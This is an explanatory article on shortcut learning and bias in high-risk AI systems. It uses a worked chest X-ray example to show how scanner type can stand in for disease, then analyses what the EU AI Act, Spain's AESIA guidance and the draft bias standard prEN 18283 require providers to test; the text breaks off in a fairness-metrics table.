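# Detecting spurious reliance and bias in high-risk AI systems under regulation

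## What it means for a model to rely on the wrong signal

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples. To build one that detects a disease in chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of images, label each "diseased" or "healthy", and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model may achieve this by using a shortcut, which is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task and may fail elsewhere, such as which scanner took the X-ray. A model shows spurious reliance only when its outputs depend on a shortcut, since the data may contain a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

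Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was responding to small changes in its handler's expression and posture. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, collect similar cases in AI, including X-ray models that learned to recognize the hospital instead of the disease and skin-lesion models that respond to a ruler in the photograph.

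This fault has since become a legal issue. Models now help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a diagnosis, and the European Union's AI Act classes many of these uses as "high-risk", the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. Regulators increasingly require the companies behind these systems to look for bias, correct it and keep monitoring for it, but they seldom specify which tests are sufficient.

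### How training produces it

During training, any signal that narrows the gap between a model's outputs and the labels is useful, because "the objective is simply to minimize error" (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, *Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026).

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) gives the example of a model trained on labelled photographs to tell land birds from water birds. Most of the water birds appear against water, and the labels don't indicate that the model should use the bird rather than the background. A model that classifies the backgrounds therefore gets most of the photographs right. Training may even be more likely to produce such a model, because backgrounds can be easier to learn than birds. Where the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut, the shortcut is also the better predictor on the available data.

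Stojnić and colleagues deliberately produced the effect with a signal that no human viewer would notice. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed every image with one of these settings, varying how often a photograph received the setting assigned to its class. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link. It fell on the original test photographs, barely for weak links but increasingly for stronger ones.

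### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, 500 from patients with a disease and 500 from healthy patients. It imaged 450 of the diseased patients on a portable scanner, which staff wheel to the bedside, and 50 on a fixed one. It imaged 50 of the healthy patients on the portable scanner and 450 on the fixed one. This link between scanner and disease is realistic. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), portable images of patients lying down are associated with severe disease, and upright images with outpatients.

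Now suppose that training arrives at the rule "portable means diseased".

| Patients | Number | The rule's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, portable scanner | 450 | diseased | 100% |
| Diseased, fixed scanner | 50 | healthy | 0% |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 50 | diseased | 0% |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 450 | healthy | 100% |

The rule classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly without using any information about their lungs. It misses every diseased patient imaged on the fixed scanner. At a second hospital, where half the patients are again diseased but scanner and disease are unrelated, 250 of the 500 diseased patients and 250 of the 500 healthy ones might have portable images. The rule would then classify only 500 of 1,000 patients correctly, which is no better than chance.

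A model that does read the lungs and is right 85% of the time in all four rows would still score 85% at the second hospital. At the first, it would score five points lower than the model that uses the shortcut, so a developer who went by the scores there would wrongly choose the shortcut model.

### Why an ordinary test does not show it

Developers usually test a model on a random portion of the collection that they set aside before training, say 200 of the 1,000 X-rays. This portion has about the same make-up as the whole, with about 90 portable and 10 fixed images among the diseased patients and the reverse among the healthy, so the rule again scores about 90%. Cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and uses each once as the test set, does not help because the link between scanner and disease is present in every part.

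In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) used 13 medical datasets, from X-rays to discharge summaries, to test how well models perform on data from a new source. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The average AUC was 0.87 on test data from the model's own source and 0.68 on matching data from elsewhere, though the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.37. Such a drop can have other causes, such as different patients or labelling habits, so the researchers also scrambled the pixels, heartbeats or letters within each record until no doctor could have read it, then trained the models again. These models still averaged 0.73 on scrambled data from their own source but only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere,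 so what they had learned was almost useless at another site.

The nearest real counterpart to the scanner example comes from photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound to map blood in tissue. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used images of 295 people, some with artery disease in the legs, taken with two devices of the same model. They chose training sets in which device and disease were linked to varying degrees, and measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. A classifier trained on a set with a phi of −0.5 did well when the link in the test data was the same or stronger, but its AUC dropped sharply as the link weakened or reversed.

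In the invented hospital, phi is 0.8. Bender and colleagues saw biased predictions from 0.25 upwards. At 0.25, the hospital would have about 312 diseased patients and 188 healthy ones on the portable scanner, an imbalance few people would notice. The threshold may not carry over to other settings, because the device in their images was very easy to recognise and the disease was hard to detect.

Sometimes a software bug creates the shortcut. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied a model that graded liver scarring in scans from three machines. Its AUC for cirrhosis on the third machine was 0.726 when all three machines contributed training data, but 0.171 when the third did not. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model tended to rank patients without cirrhosis above patients with it. The researchers traced this to a bug that had left the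 liver image empty in 115 of 460 examinations. Of the affected patients, 74 of 93 on the first two machines had cirrhosis, compared with none of 22 on the third. A model could therefore learn from the first two machines that an empty image means cirrhosis, which was always wrong on the third. Fixing the bug lowered the AUC with all three machines in training from 0.726 to 0.568, so part of the original performance had come from the bug.

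Holding out all the data from one machine or hospital is therefore a harder test than holding out random patients. A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass, because the outside data may contain the same shortcut, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) warned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

Testers who already suspect the scanner can break the results down by subgroup. Subgroup error rates are the shares of wrong answers within each group, usually with missed cases and false alarms counted separately. The portable rule misses 0% of diseased patients on the portable scanner and 100% on the fixed one. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. Researchers often form the subgroups by combining each label with each value of the suspected signal, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) does. The four rows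 of the table are these subgroups. The portable rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, compared with 85% for the model that reads lungs.

This method's main weakness is small sample sizes. The rows that expose the rule contain 50 patients each, and a random test set of 200 would include about ten from each row. In one comparison by Pritha and colleagues, the group without substantial scarring had five patients, and their results determined which of two methods had the better average.

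### Spurious reliance is not the same as bias

Here, bias means a systematic difference between groups of people in a system's data, errors or outcomes. The groups that matter most legally are those defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability on the basis of which discrimination is illegal. Bias can come from a shortcut or from other causes.

The portable rule can be free of bias. Suppose the hospital sends the same share of men as women to the portable scanner, both among the diseased and among the healthy. The rule then fails men and women equally often. An audit that compares the sexes finds no difference, even though the model is useless at the next hospital.

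By contrast, a model can be biased even when testing finds no shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes an acne classifier that missed acne considerably more often in older patients. The researchers trained versions that carried more or less information about age, and the gap did not change systematically with the amount, although a weak effect remains possible (p = 0.07). Too few examples of older patients with acne could produce such a gap without any shortcut.

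Spurious reliance and bias can occur together. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 500 healthy patients have a disability that makes it hard to stand at the fixed scanner. Forty of them have portable images, as do ten of the other 400. The rule now raises a false alarm for 40% of the healthy disabled patients and 2.5% of the other healthy patients, though its overall accuracy is still 90%. The scanner has become a proxy for disability, a variable that stands in for it, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. Deleting the "disability" field from the records would therefore not change these error rates. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool is a well-known example of both problems. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts that the tool ranked women's résumés lower because the résumés in its training data came mostly from men.

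Testing for one fault can therefore miss the other. Testers who look only for bias must still state which difference they measured, because fairness measures can conflict.

### Why no statistic can declare a signal spurious

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a compact formal definition. Divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the thing to predict. Then:

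- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

The spurious part of the input adds information about the answer during training but adds none once the system is in use. Developers can estimate from their data how much it adds during training. How much it adds in use depends on patients or applicants they have not yet seen, so someone has to decide which future conditions count. Someone also has to decide which part of the input is the core.

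The strength of a correlation does not settle either question because, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, a spurious correlation can be perfect. If the hospital had imaged every diseased patient on the portable scanner and every healthy one on the fixed scanner, no calculation on those 1,000 records could separate the machine from the disease. Whether a signal is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to sort the bird photographs by habitat, a model that relied on the bird instead of the background would be using the shortcut.

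Statisticians use a stricter definition, in which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Only 4% of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang examined used a causal definition. The other definitions were based on whether the signal generalises to new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one that a human would use (18%), and some papers fell into more than one group. The causal test would not be enough in any case, because one variable can dependably predict another when neither causes the other. For example, the height of the tide predicts the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon.

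It is debatable whether a model is wrong to rely on the use of a portable scanner. Staff bring the scanner to people who look too ill to move, so its use carries information about the patient. A tool that forecasts how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need might properly use that information. But if a tool is supposed to assess the lungs, relying on the scanner's use would only repeat what staff already suspected.

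Age is a harder case. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that uses age may be more accurate for good reason, but it may also rely on age so heavily that it misses disease in young people. Brown and colleagues treat the effect of such an attribute as the sum of a biological part and a shortcut. They count an effect as a shortcut if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to define "considerably". That definition sets a tolerance, the largest difference or effect treated as acceptable, which testers should fix before they see the results. Removing all information about age does not solve the problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that removing attributes of this kind can delete a shortcut, a legitimate medical effect, or both. Deciding whether a signal is spurious therefore requires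 a view of the causal relationships involved and the system's purpose.

### Carrying a signal and using it

Attribute encoding means that an attribute can be predicted from a model's internal representation (the numbers into which the model converts an input). It is extremely common, and it shows only that a model could use the attribute, not that it does. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a test of 11 models for images of blood cells. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from their representations with at least 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier's accuracy had almost no relation to how much performance each model lost on data from elsewhere. Bender and colleagues likewise found traces of the device inside a model whose error rates did not differ notably between devices.

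Testers can check whether a model uses a signal by changing that signal and seeing whether the output changes. One way is to use a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the suspected shortcut, such as images of the same patient taken on a portable and a fixed scanner within an hour. A model that bases its diagnosis only on the scanner type will change its answer for every patient, while a model that uses only the lungs will give the same answer for both images. Few patients have both scans, so testers often edit an image instead, and then have to show that the edit changed nothing else. This is nearly impossible for age, because older and younger chests differ in ways that matter to the diagnosis. Counterfactual pairs also can't test for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

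The same three questions apply to each of these methods: what was tested, what could the test have missed, and what claims does the result support? The hospital's 90% came from testing the model on patients from the same source as the training data. That test could have missed the model's reliance on any rule that works only while sick people go to the portable scanner. The hospital can claim that the model will do about as well on its next thousand patients if staff keep choosing scanners as they do now, but not that the model detects the disease.

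## What the EU AI Act requires providers to examine, test and monitor

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of it in July 2026. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not mention shortcuts. Most of them fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A provider must examine its data for bias, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. It is less clear whether these duties would require a provider to discover that the model in the hospital example relies on the scanner instead of the lungs.

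### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. A tool that reads chest X-rays would normally come under Annex I.

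The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 and never redesigned would therefore remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

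### A technical reading of each duty

The Act describes these duties in general terms and prescribes no particular test. For each duty, the table gives a task that would meet its aim. The wording of Article 10 comes from the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. For most other articles, the source is *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

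| Clause | Technical task | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(d), assumptions | State what each input and label stands for, then check what else predicts the label | List of assumptions and checks |
| 10(2)(f), examination for bias | Compare how often each group appears, and with which labels | Counts and label rates by group |
| 10(2)(g), measures against bias | Correct the data or the training, then compare errors before and after | Description of the change and its effect |
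| 10(2)(h), data gaps | Count the cases for each combination of label and suspected shortcut | List of small subgroups and a plan to fill them |
| 10(3), representativeness | Compare the data with the people on whom deployers will use the system | Comparison of the two populations |
| 10(4), setting of use | Collect and test data from the places of use | Results by site |
| 9, risk management | List possible failures, fix metrics and tolerances, then test | Risk file with dated thresholds and results |
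| 15(1) and (3), accuracy | Choose a metric and measure it | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use |
| 15(4), robustness | Change the scanner, site or image quality and measure the loss | Robustness test report |
| 15(4), feedback loops | Trace how outputs shape later training data | Description of the loop and the safeguards |
| 72, monitoring | Track errors by site and group after release | Monitoring plan and results |
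| 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Assemble the evidence | Technical documentation |

### What Article 10 asks of the data

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train a model, to tune it and to test it.

Article 10(2)(d) concerns assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". It is the clause closest to the idea of a shortcut, because it makes the provider responsible for deciding which part of an input properly bears on the task. In the hospital example, the provider might write that the images represent the state of the lungs. To check this, it could try to predict the diagnosis from everything except the lungs, such as the scanner, the ward and the time of day. The scanner alone would give the right answer for 90% of patients, so the images also carry other information. Labels need the same check, since "good employee" in a hiring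 tool may only record whom managers chose to promote.

Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to look for possible biases, but only those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student law paper, points out that the Act does not define bias and that the word has different meanings in psychology and statistics. If bias means a difference between groups such as men and women, the hospital's data may pass, because the scanner rule can be wrong equally often for both. If it means any systematic error, the link between scanner and disease is also a bias, and one likely to affect health. The clause leaves room for this wider meaning because it lists health and safety separately from discrimination.

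Article 10(2)(g) then requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified. The provider could collect 400 more images of diseased patients on the fixed scanner and 400 more of healthy patients on the portable one. Each of the four subgroups would then have 450 images, and the rule "portable means diseased" would be right only half the time, so learning it would not help the model during training. Discarding images until each subgroup had 50 would be cheaper but would leave only 200 of the original 1,000. Some comparisons between groups need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, and Article 4a sets the conditions for using them.

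Article 10(2)(h) covers gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, which even a large dataset can have. The hospital's test set has only about ten diseased patients from the fixed scanner, so a model that misses 20% of such patients would have an 11% chance of classifying all ten correctly (0.8 to the power of 10). With 50 patients, the chance would be about 1 in 70,000. The clause sets no minimum number of cases, so the provider has to work out how many it needs to detect a difference that matters.

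Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The empty liver scans that Pritha and colleagues traced to a software bug are clearly errors. Representativeness is more difficult because a perfectly representative data set can contain a shortcut. If the hospital images 90% of its diseased patients on the portable scanner, data that match its patients will contain the same link between scanner and disease. The balanced set of 1,800 images removes the link but no longer matches the patients. The Act does not resolve this conflict, but it lets providers meet the requirement with a combination of data sets. A provider could train on the balanced set and keep a representative one for estimating accuracy in use. Deman notes that the Act also does not explain how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently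 representative".

Article 10(4) requires data sets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. Article 42(1) presumes that a system meets this requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data from the intended setting. A model built for the first hospital with that hospital's data would qualify for this presumption even if it relied entirely on the scanner. The presumption would not apply at the second hospital. It also covers only Article 10(4), so the provider would still have to meet the other requirements.

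### Risk management, accuracy and robustness

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These thresholds are tolerances, and as Deman observes, the Act leaves providers to choose them case by case.

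That choice can determine the result. If the provider requires 85% overall accuracy, the scanner rule passes with 90%. If the provider instead requires 80% worst-group accuracy, the same rule fails with 0%, while the model that reads the lungs passes with 85% in every subgroup. Both thresholds would count as "prior defined".

Article 9 applies only to risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A model's reliance on which scanner was used should qualify, because better data can reduce it. Deman describes another possible gap. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as using an outpatient tool on bedside images, but the clause that requires countermeasures refers only to risks identified under the system's intended use. This may be a drafting mistake.

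Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both throughout the system's life. The provider must state its accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. A provider that knew about the scanner problem would therefore have to describe it in the instructions as well as stating the 90% figure.

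Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, connect this robustness requirement to research on how models perform when their input data change for reasons other than an attack. One of their examples is an upgrade to a new X-ray machine. A provider could test for this by running the model on images from machines and hospitals not represented in its training data. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

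No text specifies how large a loss in performance is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance or explain what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. The models that Ong Ly and colleagues tested did much worse, on average, on data from new sources. Most people would call that inconsistent, but the Act gives no figure for judging it. Instead, the Act tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

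Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender, for example, only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If a credit model rejects most applicants from one district, the next round of training data will contain few repayment records from there that could show the model was wrong. The lender could reduce this risk by approving a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. Systems that do not continue to learn are not entirely exempt, since Article 10(2)(f) also singles out cases where outputs influence future inputs.

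### Monitoring and documentation

Once a system is released, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether it still complies. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources. For the hospital's model, the provider would need confirmed diagnoses to count missed cases on each scanner. It should also track which patients go to which scanner, because a change in that practice could make accuracy collapse even if the model stayed the same.

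The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendments now require it to issue guidance with a template instead, by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems.

Monitoring can also uncover serious incidents, which the provider must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of errors could qualify, as could a death or injury. The provider generally must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

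Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the origin of the training data, the test procedures, signed test reports, the monitoring plan, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI classified. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI. Most concerned organisational processes or documents. A long, orderly compliance file is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested for spurious reliance.

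### Whether the duties reach what the model learned

On a narrow reading, Article 10 governs only data sets. Its wording supports this, because the quality criteria in paragraph 1 and the practices in paragraph 2 both apply to data sets. Deman describes the article as narrowly focused on input data, and argues that proxies would remain a problem even if the data met every requirement, because a model can find other variables that reveal a protected attribute. Deman reads Article 15(4) as the provision that regulates outputs, specifically to stop them from feeding bias back into a system. On the narrow reading, the provider of the hospital's model has to examine, at most, how scanner and disease are linked in its data, and does not have to find out whether the model uses that link.

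The broad reading is that Articles 10 and 15 together cover what the model learned. Article 10 offers some support for this, because testing data exist only to evaluate a system, and it would be odd to examine them for bias but ignore the system's results on them. Article 4a refers to bias detection and correction "in relation to high-risk AI systems", not data sets. The amending regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, also describe bias as something that can arise in "AI systems or models" or from the actions of deployers. Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that they have carried great authority in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

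Article 15 provides better support, since it applies to the whole system. If robustness covers a change of X-ray machine, as Nolte and colleagues suggest, it should also cover a model that fails after that change because it relies on a shortcut. An engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, lists bias mitigation itself as a measure under Article 15(4).

But Article 15 concerns performance for a purpose that the provider defines. If the provider restricts the model to the first hospital and that hospital's current way of choosing scanners, the model may stay 90% accurate for years. If the provider offers the same model to hospitals in general, a fall to 50% accuracy at the second hospital is hard to reconcile with "consistent" performance. Even then, Article 15 does not expressly require the provider to find the cause, and it does not require counterfactual pairs or any other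 direct test of spurious reliance.

The requirements do not apply yet, and no case law settles how to interpret Article 10. The narrow reading, under which Article 10 covers only the data, fits its wording better. But Articles 9 and 15 apply to the system however courts interpret Article 10, so a provider that examined only its data could still break the law if its model failed at a new site.

### What Spain's AI agency advises

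Before the amendments, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guideline on data governance under Article 10. It describes the hospital's problem more directly than the Act does. AESIA warns that if developers collect data from a single source, the system's accuracy may come to depend on that source, and tests on data from a new one may give very different results. The guideline treats this as biased data leading to biased decisions, so it does not separate spurious reliance from bias.

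Most of the practical advice concerns data quality. AESIA tells organisations to choose the qualities that each piece of data needs, define a control for each quality, run the controls, report the results and fix the faults in order of priority. Its main example is a system that recommends employees for promotion. One control checks that every employee has a joining date, and another checks that no one left the company before joining it. The report should give the results, the requirements, the time of each check and the people responsible.

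These controls are useful, but the hospital's data could pass all of them. Every record could have a scanner type, a valid date and a correct diagnosis. The problem is the relationship between two correct fields, which checks for missing or contradictory entries do not measure. Organisations may add qualities of their own, so a provider could include a control that measures how strongly the scanner, site or date predicts the label and raises an alert when the result exceeds a set limit.

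The guideline also gives Article 10(2)(d) a modest role, matching it to an early step in which developers decide what information the system needs, such as blood sugar and heart rate for an insulin pump. A provider that followed only this step would list its inputs without checking what else could be inferred from them.

### What deployers have to do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

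A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. AESIA interprets this to mean that the deployer should apply the same measures as the provider. This matters for shortcuts because the hospital, not the provider, buys scanners and decides which patients are scanned on each one. A hospital that replaced its fixed scanner could change the model's accuracy without changing the software.

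Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

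The fundamental rights impact assessment does not require the deployer to test the model. It relies on what the provider discloses, so a shortcut the provider missed will probably be missing from the assessment too. The duty also covers only Annex III systems. A city that uses AI to assess welfare applications has to carry out the assessment, while a public hospital that uses an X-ray tool covered only by Annex I does not. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

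### Who checks

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, with no outside body, for every Annex III area except biometrics. A company that sells hiring software therefore chooses the metrics, sets the tolerances, runs the tests and decides whether the software has passed. The authorities can demand its documentation and data later, but the company does not need their approval before putting the software on sale. The Commission can require outside assessment in more areas.

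Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in place of those standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

AI systems in regulated products go through the assessment procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. For many medical devices, a notified body carries out the assessment. It can demand further tests or run its own if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, manufacturers can do this only if they have also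 applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already offer protection equal to or better than the AI Act's, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

Many providers build on a model that another company trained. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Without such access, the provider may be able to test the model's behaviour but not examine its training data.

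Whoever makes the assessment has to decide which tests are sufficient, and the Act leaves it mainly to harmonised standards to specify this. Once the Official Journal cites these European technical standards, a system that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those that the standards cover. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft.

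## The draft European bias standard and the rule on sensitive data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias but does not list any. The draft standard prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, would set out a procedure for meeting that requirement. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing it at the European Commission's request. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the committee circulated a working draft in March, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) proposed adding guidance on mitigating bias. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

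The standard will have no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC wanted their AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). To save time, they decided to let some drafts skip the final formal vote if the vote at the public comment stage is positive (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Even so, prEN 18283 will almost certainly miss the date.

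### The procedure

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the main steps. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric and justifies the choice. It sets its tolerances before testing and records everything in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

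For hiring software, one entry in the profile might name applicants with a disability as the group and the rejection of qualified applicants as the risk. The metric could be the share of qualified applicants whom the software selects, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The provider could set the tolerance at ten points from the start, but because it has to commit in advance, it can't set five, find a gap of seven, and then raise the tolerance to ten.

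The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, who has to show through testing that the system is acceptable. This matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the software selects 16 of 20 qualified men and 12 of 20 qualified women. The default assumption in a conventional significance test is that there is no difference, and these data would not be enough to reject it, because chance could easily produce a 20-point gap in groups this small. If the provider instead has to show that the gap is below ten points, the same result fails, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 48 points and the true gap could be far above the tolerance.

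Testing is mandatory for the data and for the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. The output of hiring software is a score or a recommendation, and the outcome is who gets the job. Testing only the scores would not show whether recruiters follow low scores for older applicants but overrule them for younger ones.

The result also depends on which groups the provider lists. In the hospital example, the rule "portable means diseased" passes if the bias profile covers only sex but fails if it also covers disability. Scanner type is not a ground of discrimination in the Charter, so a provider that considered only the Charter's grounds would have no reason to compare scanners.

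The draft's official scope is wider than the Charter's list, but it leaves much to companies' judgment. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, the draft also covers bias that the provider and deployer regard as unwanted, given how they have specified the system. A provider that specifies a model for use on any scanner could therefore count a performance gap between scanners as unwanted bias, while a provider whose specification never mentions scanners might not.

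### Whether the draft asks why a disparity arises

Suppose that hiring software selects 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. The fix for this 20-point gap depends on its cause. The provider would need more data if the software learned from too few women, a different model if it penalises career breaks, and new labels if the existing ones reflect the preferences of past managers.

The steps that Napolitano describes would measure this gap, but none of them requires the provider to find its cause. DIN's summary addresses causes only by distinguishing bias in data from bias that results from "algorithmic factors, such as algorithm design choices". A provider can acknowledge both sources without tracing a particular disparity to either. Going by these descriptions, a provider following the draft would check for a disparity and decide for itself how far to investigate the cause.

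The Commission's original 2023 request, quoted in *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), called for procedures to detect and address biases and the "potential for proxy discrimination or any other relevant shortcomings in data". Error rates by group can't identify a proxy, because they don't show which input the model used. The Commission replaced that request in 2025 with one adapted to the final Act.

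Without a diagnosis, a provider can close the gap between men and women without removing the spurious reliance. For example, it could lower the cut-off score for women until the software selected 80% of qualified women. The software would still penalise career breaks, including men's, and women without a break would gain an advantage they didn't need. Separate cut-offs for men and women may also be illegal discrimination.

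Measuring a disparity is useful even when its cause is disputed. Napolitano recounts an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that Facebook in France showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. The percentages can't show whether the system relied on sex, on a proxy for it or on real differences in interest. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France nevertheless found in 2025 that the system was discriminatory.

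### Four ways to compare groups

Napolitano illustrates the choice of metric with four common definitions of fairness. Some of them also appear in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), an earlier technical report on bias. For a tool that selects job applicants, they are:

- **Demographic parity:** the tool selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group.
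- **Equal false positive rates**, also called predictive equality: it selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group.
- **Predictive parity:** the same share of the selected people are qualified in each group.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified in group A and 100 in group B. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

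| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 of 600 | 90 of 900 |
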